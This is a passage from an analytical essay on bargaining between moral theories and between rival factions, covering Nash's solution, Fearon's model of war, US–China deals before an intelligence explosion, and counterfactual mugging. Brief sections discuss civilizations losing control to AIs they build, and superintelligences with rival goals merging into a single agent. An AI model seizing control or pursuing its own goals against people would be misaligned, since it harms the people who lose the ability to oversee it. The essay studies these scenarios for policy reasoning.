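| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Half the bricks on each | 0 | 0 |
| Even draw between A and B | 15 | 7.5 |

(In the story, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive if you block neither shaft, which would score 18 and 9, but the paper's calculations use 16 and 8. The argument works either way.)

Literally dividing the bricks is the worst option on both views. The even draw is much better, and blocking neither shaft is better still. Nash's solution is to block neither shaft, whichever default is used.

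The choice of default matters a great deal when credences are unequal. Suppose your credence in Singer's view is 90%. The draw is then worth 19 on Singer's view and 5.5 on Kagan's, and Nash's solution is to block Shaft B with a probability of about 79% and otherwise block neither. But if a 90/10 division of the bricks also kills every animal, the budget default stays at (0, 0), and the solution is still to block neither. The same would be true at 99%. A theory with a tiny share of the bricks has as much influence as its rival because that share is enough to ruin the outcome on both views.

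Kaczmarek and colleagues regard dividing the bricks as absurd and treat Mining Safari as a choice between separate options, with a lottery as the default. But dividing money can raise a similar problem. In Heiyau's case, the lottery gave the insect view only a 1% chance of sabotaging the pesticide factories. If the sabotage costs 1% of her money, a budget allows that view's sub-agent to pay for it in full. The sub-agent then has its favourite outcome and no reason to trade, so the sabotage goes ahead. A defender of budgets could forbid the sub-agents to use their property to harm others, as the law does, but moral theories disagree about what counts as harm.

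In Procreation, the shares cancel out instead. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. If they receive fractions f, c and m of her savings, the values on the two theories are

$$u_1=10f-10c+3m,\qquad u_2=-10f+10c+3m$$

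Giving half to each of the first two programmes is worth 0 on both theories, the same as doing nothing. An even lottery between them is also worth 0 on average, because each theory has an equal chance of 10 and −10. Spending everything on bed nets is worth 3 on both theories and is Nash's solution from either default.

Since the values are linear, the two defaults are equal at any credences. With 80% credence in total utilitarianism, both are worth 6 on that theory and −6 on anti-natalism. The utilitarian sub-agent would now refuse to spend everything on bed nets, because that would lower its value from 6 to 3. Plant considers a case in which one sub-agent has £1,000 and its opponent has £1, and suggests that the richer one might prefer not to compromise. A small compromise would still help both. If each moves £1 to a cause they both value, the gap between their opposed spending stays the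 same and the shared cause gains £2. In Jane's case, Nash's solution spends about 56% on fertility, 44% on bed nets and nothing on contraception, which is worth about 6.9 on total utilitarianism and −4.3 on anti-natalism.

### Choices that allow no division

A budget gives no guidance when a person must choose a single act. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. Their first proposal is to decide by lottery. Each theory gets a ticket whose chance of winning equals your credence in it, and the sub-agents may make contracts before the draw. In Mining Safari, they agree to block neither shaft. In the trolley case, one theory's gain is always the other's loss, so the sub-agents make no contract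 and you push George with probability 10%. One of the three authors finds this plausible, but another finds it "wildly unattractive".

Their second proposal keeps the lottery as the default, but you never hold it. The sub-agents bargain as if you will, and you then take the option with the highest probability after their contracts. You therefore don't push George. But when no contract is available, you take the more probable option however little its supporters have at stake. If you have 51% credence in a theory that slightly favours pushing George and 49% in one on which pushing him is an atrocity, you should push him under this proposal.

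Plant objects to lotteries on similar grounds, using a case much like the earlier one about eating meat. Plant prefers a trade over time, in which the diner orders salad now and later does more charity work than the strict view demands.

Lloyd gives a numerical example of such a trade. A person with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now on D or E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E or F. A unit of D, E or F is worth 10, 2 or 1 on the first theory, and 1, 2 or 10 on the second. If each theory's sub-agent spends half of each payment separately, the result is worth 750 on both theories. If the first theory's sub-agent controls the whole first payment and the second theory's controls the whole second, the result is worth 1,100 on both. Drawing lots with even odds for control of each payment also has an expected value of 750 on both theories, so the trade gains 350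 over either default.

Trades like this require the person to consider several decisions together, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raised this difficulty with Jenny's two choices. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Nobody can settle every detail of the rest of their life, but Jenny can decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should let two die and give to reduce extinction risk. This is a sensible limit for choices she can foresee. For uncertain future choices, Lloyd allows conditional contracts and revises them to match what the sub-agents would have agreed to if the person had always had the evidence and credences they have now.

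### Which default explains proportional shares?

An obvious objection is that the budget assumes what it is meant to explain. Jane divides her fortune according to her credences because the model starts by dividing it that way among the moral theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "builds in" Proportionality. They reply that the initial shares follow from the comparison with a market, in which owners start with definite entitlements and trade only when both gain. The model also explains when to depart from proportional shares, as Jane should in Procreation.

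The reply only partly succeeds. A market needs some initial division of property, whether equal or very unequal, but the idea of a market doesn't determine which division is fair. The reason for giving a theory 80% of the money when one has 80% credence in it must come from elsewhere, most likely from the intuition about Torn Up that the model was built to capture.

The lottery explains a little more than the budgets do. It also takes the credences as given, and it needs a reason to turn them into chances of deciding. But it doesn't assume an 80/20 division of the money, since the winner of the draw controls all of it. It follows from the lottery that bargaining permits only divisions worth at least as much as an 80/20 split. This explanation depends on linear values, so it fails for Lloyd's donor once the health theory is averse to risk.

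A lottery can also produce nearly the same division as a budget. When a resource comes in indivisible units, Lloyd holds a separate draw for each unit. If a theory has an 80% chance of winning each draw, it has about a 95% chance of getting between 72% and 88% of 100 units, or between 79.2% and 80.8% of 10,000 units. As the units get smaller, the result approaches a fixed 80/20 division.

With square-root utilities, both sides prefer many draws to one, and a fixed division to either. A single draw for everything is worth 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, ten draws for a tenth each are worth about 0.89 and 0.41, and a fixed 80/20 division is worth 0.894 and 0.447. Risk-averse theories therefore have a reason to move from the lottery towards a budget, but this doesn't make the budget the disagreement point. If a single draw decides everything when bargaining fails, A can still hold out for 82% of the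 resources instead of 80%.

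## Rival factions bargaining before a winner is known

A winner-take-all lottery between moral theories is hypothetical, but it may fairly describe what happens when groups racing to control the same future make no deal. In a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik proposed that such groups compare any deal with their chance of winning outright. If faction i wins with probability p_i and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting on is worth 100p_i to it, so it has no reason to accept a deal worth less.

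In his example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks). He assumes the winner could impose its values everywhere. If each side is equally likely to win, fighting is worth 50 to each.

A deal can do better because the ecologists lose little by making some concessions. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. They could keep some members of every species and add robot or simulated wildlife that doesn't suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side might value this package at about 60. The number is invented, but there is good reason to expect some gain, since each side gives up what matters least to it.

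Tomasik compares a faction in this position to the founders of a startup who have an offer to sell. Google offered $5.75 billion for the discount website Groupon in 2010. Groupon refused, and by 2012 the stock market valued the company at less than that. Founders who refuse an offer keep a gamble on future growth, so a good price has to reflect that growth as well as the company's present size. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow a great deal, so he would not settle early for little. The comparison is imperfect because investors put a price on a startup, but there is no market price for a movement's chance of ruling the future, so factions may disagree about the odds. A founder who sells also gets the money at once, while a faction that settles has to trust its rival to keep the deal.

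With three or more factions, giving each at least 100p_i may not be enough, because some could do better by joining forces. Suppose three factions have equal chances, but any two that combine would beat the third 80% of the time. Each pair would then want at least 80 between them. No division of 100 gives every pair that much, since that would take at least 120 in total.

### War as a costly lottery

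The same reasoning appears in the study of war. Because war destroys lives and resources, both sides should prefer a settlement that avoids fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examines what prevents rational leaders from finding one.

In his model, states A and B divide a stock of size 1, and x is A's share. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, on the same scale as the stock. If neither state minds risk, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers a peaceful division if x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which means that x is less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer any division in the range

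$$p-c_A<x<p+c_B$$

The range of divisions that both factions prefer to fighting is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. If A has an 80% chance of winning, and fighting would cost A 5% of the resources' value and B 10%, both prefer any division that gives A between 75% and 90%. In Fearon's example, two states can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight over it at even odds. War is worth an expected $30 to each, so each would accept any share above $30 to avoid it.

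The model assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, that neither side enjoys risk for its own sake, and that the stock can be divided finely. Fearon considers none of these assumptions very strong, though he allows that Hitler may have liked such gambles.

The costs in the formula are fractions of the prize's value. In a contest for the whole long-run future, each side might lose only a millionth of that value even in a terrible war. The range would then be two millionths wide, and two risk-neutral sides would have almost nothing to gain from peace. Risk aversion would widen the range, as in the earlier square-root example.

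Tomasik reads Fearon as putting the agreement at roughly each side's probability of winning. Fearon shows only that the odds limit the agreement to a range that includes this division. Where it falls in that range depends on how the two sides bargain. In one version of the model, A takes as much as it likes and B must accept this or fight. A then takes p + c_B, or 90% in the example, which leaves B no better off than it would be in a war.

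### Why the factions might fight anyway

One obstacle is that each side has private information and reasons to bluff. Suppose A thinks war is equally likely to cost B 0.02 or 0.15. If A's chance of winning, p, is 0.8 and its own cost is 0.05, A can demand 82% and be sure of peace, or demand 95% and run a 50% risk of war. The larger demand is worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85 on average, which is more than 0.82, so A takes the risk. A warning from B would not help, because B would give the same warning whether its costs were high or low. In July 1914, Russia warned German leaders that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and they dismissed the warning as bluster.

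Another possible obstacle is a prize that nobody can divide, such as the Spanish throne, over which France and Prussia went to war in 1870. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, since the parties could pay each other, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when the prize is indivisible, there are always agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, but the two sides can't commit to keeping them.

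Suppose A and B peacefully draw lots for a throne worth 1 to each of them, with A given an 80% chance and B a 20% chance, and B loses. Accepting the result gives B nothing. If B could still win a war 20% of the time and would lose 0.1 by fighting, war would be worth 0.1 to B, so B fights. A draw therefore settles the matter only if something stops the loser from trying again. When the factions' actual contest decides the winner, the loser usually can't try again, and the remaining problem is making the winner keep to the agreement.

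The commitment problem is worst when power is about to shift. Suppose the stock yields 1 unit of value a year, and both sides value a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit this year, so the whole stream is worth 10 units today. B has a 50% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance from next year on, and B loses 1 unit by fighting, whether or not it wins. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units to B.

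If B waits, A will later leave it only what a war would then be worth to B, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, or 0.1 a year. Even if A gives B this year's whole yield, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to B. So B attacks, although both sides would do better with a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, than with war. Fearon stresses that B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, and that it need not fear a later attack. A race for control of the future is the extreme case, in which one side's chance of winning ends at 100%.

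Compromise can be rare even between groups without armies. Tomasik quotes a 2008 suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control should redirect some of their opposing spending to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranged this. He suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, or that the less effective side may reject any ratio other than one to one because accepting it would mean admitting that it is less effective.

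### Two great powers at even odds

Forethought applies the idea to the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves extremely fast. In its example, each country has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of almost everything. The case for a deal depends on both countries being risk-averse about their share of resources, accepting that one of them will win without a deal, and agreeing on the odds.

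Each country now has 10 units of resources. The winner of the contest would have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, which is 4 for winning and 0 for losing. At even odds, the contest has an expected utility of 2, the same as having 100 units for certain. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

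The table gives results for other odds. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to be as well off as it would expect to be from the contest. The last column, which is not in Forethought's essay, gives the stronger side's share under Nash's solution.

| Stronger side's chance | Least it will accept | Least the weaker side will accept | Surplus | Share under Nash's solution |
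|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 50.0% |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 98.5% |

At even odds, both countries would accept any division between about 1% and 99%, so the lottery rules out few divisions. Both would accept an even split until one side's chance of winning exceeds about 92%. Nash's solution nevertheless gives each side a share close to its chance of winning. On the logarithmic scale, a stronger side with chance p can gain nearly 4(1 − p) from a deal, and the weaker side nearly 4p. For these utilities, Nash's solution makes the two shares inversely proportional to the gains, so the ratio of the stronger side's share to the weaker side's is close to p to 1 − p.

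Forethought favours an early deal between the powers, while their odds of winning are still close to even, partly because it hopes a divided world would concentrate less power and leave room for people with different moral views to trade. It also argues that waiting reduces the expected surplus from a deal. Today's estimate of the odds is the average of the possible later estimates, and the surplus at that average is larger than the average surplus after the odds have moved.

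But the surplus overstates the loss from a short delay. Suppose the odds are about to shift from even to 90/10 for one side or the other. The surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, but the two countries will still have 10,000 units to divide. If they then split the surplus equally, the stronger will get about 6,990 units and the weaker about 3,010. Before the shift, an even chance of either amount is worth as much to each side as a certain 4,590 units, so by waiting each loses about 8% of the 5,000 it would get by settling now. Each would lose far more by waiting until someone has won, because that gamble is worth only 100 units to each side.

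### The case against locking in

The main objection Forethought considers is that people would make permanent decisions before they were wise enough, and later see that their reasoning was bad even given what they knew at the time. For example, someone might sell a claim to future resources because they couldn't imagine a use for them, and have no way to earn them back. This is different from regretting an insurance premium because the house didn't burn down, since buying the insurance may still have been the right decision.

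The essay's cautionary case is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small number of insiders became extremely rich.

Forethought considers several safeguards. A society could test whether people understand a deal before they enter it, let an impartial body cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made, or stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their future resources. Deals could also expire. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But an expiry date gives each side a reason to race for a stronger position before the next round of talks, and the new terms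 will reflect the power each side has gained.

Another safeguard is to limit early deals to who owns the resources and leave their use undecided. This answers much of the objection for deals between great powers, because a country that owns half of future resources can still change its mind about how to use them. It does less to protect individuals who sell their claims for too little. Forethought concludes that power-sharing between major powers is the most promising kind of early deal and also the hardest to bring about.

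### When the winner can ignore the lottery

Before the contest, the lottery default is also a forecast of what happens without a deal. Once A has won, it can be expected to keep everything without a deal, but the lottery default is still 0.8 and 0.2. If A cares only about its own share, honouring an 80/20 deal then leaves it worse off by a fifth of the stock.

If both factions expect the winner to break its promise to share resources, a deal made before the winner is known leaves them with the same lottery they would face without a deal. Fear of retaliation can make the winner keep its promise only while the loser can still retaliate.

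A contract with a deposit is the most familiar remedy, but it is hard to make the deposit large enough. If the countries in Forethought's example put their present 10 units in escrow with a third party and agreed to an even split, the winner would gain about 5,000 units by cheating and lose only 10. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the power shift problem. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI to threaten their survival. Spending money in advance proves little, because an aggressive state would also pay to avoid an early attack. Leaders and their aims may also change, so proof of good intentions now may not reassure rivals about the future.

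Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. This avoids having to return the deposit on some date, after which nothing would back the promise. The proposal doesn't settle how many chips would be enough, or whether a country with such an advantage could take them back.

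A smaller promise is easier to secure. In Forethought's example, if the winner only has to leave the loser 1% of the stock, or 100 units, each side's expected utility before the contest rises from 2 to about 3.0, compared with 3.7 for an even split. A 1% guarantee therefore provides nearly three fifths of the benefit of an even split, and the winner gains only 1% of the stock by breaking it. When the sides are this averse to losing everything, a modest deal that the winner will probably keep may be better than a proportional deal it would probably break.

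Private individuals can rely on courts to enforce only some deals. Forethought compares two ways people might come to own stars. If a government auctions them, two people can bet today's money on the outcome, keep the stakes in escrow, and let the winner buy more stars. If the government instead gives every citizen an equal claim, people who want to trade their shares in advance have to promise future income, and courts in most common law countries generally don't enforce the transfer of income from contracts that don't yet exist.

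### Shared control

Another approach is to prevent either side from winning outright. Under Forethought's proposal for balanced growth, both powers expand in step, and each can punish the other for taking more than agreed. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing, both care enough about the future, and no single act of cheating is decisive. Fearon explains the last condition with two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings don't make them safer, because the first betrayal ends the meetings. Forethought concedes that a power might build a decisive technology in secret.

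The powers could also build an enforcer together, such as a military force run by AI systems that both have inspected and that follow only the terms of the deal. Verification would be difficult because, as Patell and Guest point out, a rival would have to trust the systems it knew about and also be sure that no secret ones existed. Since AI helps design later AI, each system would also have to refuse to build a successor without the same commitments. If that worked, it could preserve bad principles as reliably as good ones.

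Rival factions could also go further and merge fully. The reference page *Values handshakes* quotes blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, in which one superintelligence wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with thumbtacks. If the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, both could rewrite themselves as a single agent that pursues the two goals in a 60/40 mix. The merged agent could use each resource for the product it suits best, without any trading, and outsiders would face one agent instead of two rivals. After the merger, there would be no separate winner who could break the deal.

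The story oversimplifies the proportions. If a unit of matter makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack, an agent that maximizes 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks will make only paperclips. To produce a 60/40 mix, it could maximize the product of the two counts, each raised to the power of its weight, as in the weighted Nash solution with a default of zero.

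Alexander also imagines that such minds might know in advance who would win. If so, the odds would be 100% and 0%, and the weaker mind's only leverage would be the damage it could do. Minds would therefore merge in proportion to their odds only if they could read each other well enough to trust the merger but couldn't foresee who would win a war.

Distance creates another problem for any division of space. Tomasik calculates that representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years wide, would need about 110 million years for each round of talks. Nobody at the centre could force a distant galaxy to comply. He suggests that the factions settle everything before anyone leaves, and that every region have the same balance of factions, so that each faction can check the others locally. But he doubts that minds that go on learning for billions of years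 would keep their original goals, and the local balance might not last either.

### Honouring a deal that nobody made

If there is no contract and no shared control, the loser gets a share only if the winner's own values lead it to give one. If A wins, it might honour the terms it and B would have agreed to before the contest. If A dislikes risk, it would have preferred a guaranteed 80/20 split to the lottery. B can argue that A should not reject those terms merely because it won.

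A can answer that it never signed an agreement. It also knows that it won, and keeping everything is now worth 1 to it. The appeal to what A would have agreed to is weakest in the linear case, where the lottery gives exactly proportional shares. A doesn't mind risk in that case, so it would have had no positive reason to prefer the split to the lottery.

A self-interested party has more reason to comply with a reciprocal policy, under which the winner shares resources with the loser only if it judges that the loser would have done the same. Each side then benefits, before the contest, from being a party that would share. The policy works only if the winner can tell whether the loser was sincere, which a very advanced AI might be able to do from records of the loser's plans. If each side expects nothing from the other, neither has a reason to share. And since nobody wrote the agreement down,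 even a willing winner has to work out which odds to base the division on.

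## Whose probability of winning, and fixed at what time

Each side's probability of winning changes as evidence arrives, so the division depends on when the probabilities are fixed. Suppose A and B start with equal chances, and a test of strength then predicts the winner with 90% accuracy, whichever of them is going to win. A's chance of winning rises to 90% if the test favors A and falls to 10% if it favors B. If each side's share equals its chance of winning, as in the linear case, A gets half of the stock if the chances are fixed before the test, 90% or 10% if they are fixed after it, and all of it if they are fixed once A has won.

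### Before or after the news

In advance, neither date favours A. The sign is equally likely to be good or bad, so A's expected later chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The same is true for other starting odds. If A starts at 80%, it has a 74% chance of a good sign, which raises its odds to about 97%, and a 26% chance of a bad one, which lowers them to about 31%. The average is again 80%. For any set of possible signs s,

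$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{A wins}\mid s)=P(\text{A wins})$$

A party that expects its chance of winning to rise has made a mistake and should raise its estimate now. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik remarks that moral beliefs, unlike the stock market, don't follow a random walk. A movement can therefore expect to gain supporters, but its present odds of winning should already include that growth.

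Parties with linear utility don't care when they fix the odds, because their expected shares are the same either way. Risk-averse parties, such as the two great powers in Forethought's example, usually do. If A and B have square-root utilities and use Nash's solution with the lottery as the disagreement point, each gets half by settling before the test. If they wait, one gets about 92% and the other about 8%, and each values that gamble only as much as a certain 39%.

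Settling early can also help a party with linear utility, A, if its rival, B, is cautious. If B has square-root utility, A gets 63% by settling at even odds. If A waits for the test, it gets either 95% or 15%, an average of 55%. Settling early is in effect selling B insurance, and there is less risk left to insure once the test has removed most of the uncertainty.

Bargaining theorists have turned this preference for early settlement into a condition on bargaining rules. When the disagreement point is uncertain, each party must like settling now, with the expected payoffs as the disagreement point, at least as much as waiting to learn the actual one. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, call this condition disagreement point concavity and refer readers to work by Chun and Thomson from 1990.

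Nash's solution doesn't always meet this condition. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a compromise is worth 0.7 to both parties, and they can also use lotteries. A's chance of winning is 55%, and news will soon change it to 45% or 65%, with equal probability. If they settle now, Nash's solution is the compromise. If they wait, it is still the compromise if A's chance falls to 45%, but if A's chance rises to 65%, it gives A 0.75 and B about 0.58. Waiting therefore raises A's expected payoff from 0.7 to 0.725 and lowers B's from 0.7 to about 0.64.

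Bossert and Peters study more pessimistic parties, who know two possible disagreement points and judge a rule by the smaller of the two gains it would give them. They prove that if a rule leaves no way to raise everyone's smaller gain, it must always pick a point on the frontier, and moving the disagreement point must never raise one party's gain while lowering another's. The equal-gains rule meets both conditions, but Nash's solution fails the second. In the example, it gives A a gain of 0.15 and B a gain of 0.25 at the present odds, but gives A 0.25 and B 0.15 if A's chance drops to 45%.

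### Choosing a date

Parties who sign a deal use the odds as they see them at the time. If nobody signed anything and A has already won, A needs another reason to choose a date for the odds. A could choose the last moment when both sides could still have made a deal. This stays close to what a real negotiation would have produced, but it gives B almost nothing if A was far ahead by then. A could also choose the start of the contest, though that may be unclear. Or A could choose a time before anyone knew anything about the parties' strengths, when each might have had an equal chance, but this again raises the problem of how to count the parties.

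Risk aversion favours early dates but doesn't single one out. On any date, two risk-averse parties typically do better by settling then than later, and the same was true the day before. A party that has just learned that its chance of winning is 90% also won't want to settle as if it were still 50%. The choice is even more arbitrary in the linear case, because neither party had a reason beforehand to prefer one date, yet the date determines whether A owes B half of the stock or a tenth.

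Even with an agreed date, the old odds can be hard to recover. Suppose that before the test, A was either strong, with a 90% chance of winning, or weak, with a 10% chance. Nobody knew which, and both seemed equally likely. Given that A won, the probability that it was strong is 90%, so in hindsight the best estimate of its chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A could claim 82% of the stock on this basis, while B could reply that everyone at the time would have said 50%. B has the better argument if the aim is to find the deal they would have made, because they could have bargained only on what they knew then. But if A had secretly seen the test result, the two sides would have had different estimates, so there would be no single estimate to recover.

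### Settled facts that nobody has worked out

Some contests depend on facts that are already settled. If A was more competent all along, its 50% chance only ever described people's ignorance.

Contributors to an online forum have debated an extreme case in which many civilizations each risk losing control of their future to an AI they build. Suppose each puts its chance of keeping control at 50%, but could learn by thinking harder that the chance is almost 100% or almost zero. They consider a mutual insurance deal in which those that keep control would spend a small part of their resources paying the AIs elsewhere to spare the people who lost it. If they care enough about survival, all of them would want this deal before thinking harder. Afterwards, those that found their chance was almost 100% would have no selfish reason to take part.

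A sceptic can object that nobody joins a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour, but the smoker and the person refusing might both gladly have joined at the age of ten, before either had smoked.

A harder objection is that a civilization needs competence to judge the offer, yet thinking about the offer too carefully would disqualify it. On this view, an agent should ignore a fact only if it gains more from the offer than from knowing the fact. It loses little by ignoring a distant digit of pi, but a great deal by ignoring how well it reasons. Defenders answer that a much later and wiser successor would hand over the resources, and that it could set aside the question of its ancestors' competence without reasoning any worse. This is a good answer for the successor, but it does little to help a civilization that has to decide today how much to rely on the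 scheme.

The pool may also have too few survivors to contribute if the task is so hard that nearly all the civilizations fail together. The defenders think that even then more than one in a thousand would probably survive, and that this would be enough because sparing people takes few resources. If one in a thousand survives, each survivor gives a millionth of its resources, and overhead and distance reduce the value of those contributions a thousandfold, the failed civilizations could still count on about a trillionth of what they lost. A and B don't have this problem, since one of them is sure to win.

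### Counterfactual mugging

The forum debate draws on a thought experiment from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what you would do, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You had no chance to commit in advance, and you will never meet Omega again. Before the toss, being a person who pays had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Now that the coin has landed tails, paying loses you $100 and gains you nothing.

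Theories of rational choice differ on whether to pay. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, recommends refusing. So does evidential decision theory, which considers what an act is evidence for. Updateless decision theory recommends paying, because it evaluates the decision across both ways the coin could have landed.

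Another post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, is about where the 0.5 in this calculation comes from. With a coin, there was a time before the toss when either result could still happen. If Omega instead decides by whether the twentieth digit of pi is odd, there was never such a time. Then 0.5 is the probability only for someone who doesn't know the digit, and A's competence is more like the digit than the coin.

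If A wins and gives B a fifth of the stock, A is in the same position as the person who pays Omega, since A would have received four fifths if B had won. But Omega's game offers a large expected profit, while an 80/20 split offers none to a party whose utility is linear in resources. A would have gained from agreeing to the split beforehand only if A were risk-averse.

The case for paying is that people who pay do better on average, and learning how the coin landed doesn't make paying a bad policy. In a symmetrical version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid after the other result. People who pay always end up with $9,900, while those who refuse get nothing.

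The symmetrical version is less persuasive than it looks, because its money arrives in the real world. In the original, the $10,000 exists only in a situation that didn't happen, so someone who cares only about what does happen can refuse without contradicting themselves. The case for paying also depends on which hypothetical rewards one considers. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. With these payoffs, paying is the better policy only if No-mega is less than about half as likely to appear as Omega. Similarly, A might have won because allies joined it expecting it to keep everything.

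Another comment gives a more ordinary example. Only two tickets remain in a draw for $10,000, and while you are out, a friend spends $100 to buy you one. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Many people would pay him, but he did spend the $100 on your behalf, and you want to keep his friendship. B's claim on A would be similarly stronger if B had given something up, for example by passing up a chance to sabotage A because it expected a share. Otherwise, B's claim is weak, because B is asking A to pay for a benefit that A never received.

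### When the parties disagree about the odds

Suppose now that A and B disagree about the odds, with A putting its own chance of winning at 70% and B putting its own at 60%. These add up to 130%, so no single lottery has these odds, and each side works out its fallback from a different one. If their utilities are linear, they can't agree, because A wants at least 70% of the stock and B at least 60%. With square-root utilities, A would accept 49% and B 36%, which leaves 15% to bargain over.

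| Each party's estimate of its own chance (A, B) | A's share, linear utilities | Least each accepts, square-root utilities (A, B) | A's share, square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 70% | 49%, 9% | 71.6% |
| 70%, 60% | No deal | 49%, 36% | 56.5% |
| 40%, 30% | 55% | 16%, 9% | 54.7% |

A party that is more confident of winning gets a larger share, as long as its confidence doesn't prevent a deal. By raising its estimate from 30% to 60%, B increases its share in the square-root case from about 28% to about 43%, whether or not it has any grounds for the change. Square-root parties can still agree as long as the squares of their two estimates add up to no more than 1, so a deal is possible even if each is 70% sure of winning. Linear parties need some other reason to settle. For example, if fighting would destroy a quarter of the stock, estimates of 70% and 60% would give them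 fallbacks of 52.5% and 45%, so a deal would be barely possible.

Tomasik hopes that very rational parties would rarely face this problem. People can want different things without anyone being mistaken, but the facts are the same for everyone. If you had grown up in your rival's circumstances, you would have your rival's starting assumptions, or priors. Following the economist Robin Hanson, Tomasik argues that two people with no reason to trust one brain over the other should merge their priors into a common one. A theorem by Robert Aumann then implies that their final estimates should agree if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

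Tomasik admits that real people lack the time and computing power to converge completely, and that many reject the argument. He also warns that converging can backfire if only one person does it. Suppose Alice thinks there are 180 countries in the world and Bob thinks there are 210. If both move to the middle, or if neither moves and they act on their average, they use 195, the number that the US State Department recognizes. If only Bob moves to the middle, their average is 187.5, which is less accurate. Alice and Bob both want the right answer, but when A and B argue about the odds, whoever gives way also gets a smaller share, so each has a reason to be stubborn even if both know the theorem.

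Treutlein assumes a common prior in the model of cooperation between distant agents, but calls this unrealistic for humans and warns that dropping it could break the analysis. Even with a common prior, differing beliefs make trade less valuable. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types of agent get square-root returns from the resources that others devote to their goals. Cooperation raises each agent's expected utility by 41% if it thinks others are equally likely to be of either type, but by only 5% if it thinks 75% of others are of its own type. With logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources, the gain falls by a smaller proportion, from 93% to 30%.

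Even people who start with identical priors can disagree if they don't all know what kind of information the others have, according to a footnote in a 2013 draft of *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*.

### Gains that depend on someone being wrong

In the last row of the table, both linear parties are pessimistic, and each expects to gain 15% of the stock from a deal. Because they are linear, they would have nothing to gain if they agreed on the odds. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) explain why such gains are suspect in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*.

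In one example, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They bet their dollars on it, and each expects to end up with $1.33. But they have only $2 between them, and they can't both be right about the chance. Swapping an apple for a banana, by contrast, can make both people better off without either having made a mistake.

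Gilboa and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs, and if they would also all prefer it under some single shared belief. In another of their examples, Agnes thinks her idea for a company has a 90% chance of success, but she won't risk her own $1 million. Barry, an investor who doesn't mind risk, thinks the chance is 30% and would still pay the $1 million for half of the profit. The deal passes because both would also want it if they shared Agnes's belief. When two equally risk-averse people divide a fixed total, changes that make each person's amount vary less with what happens pass the test, and changes that expose both to more risk fail.

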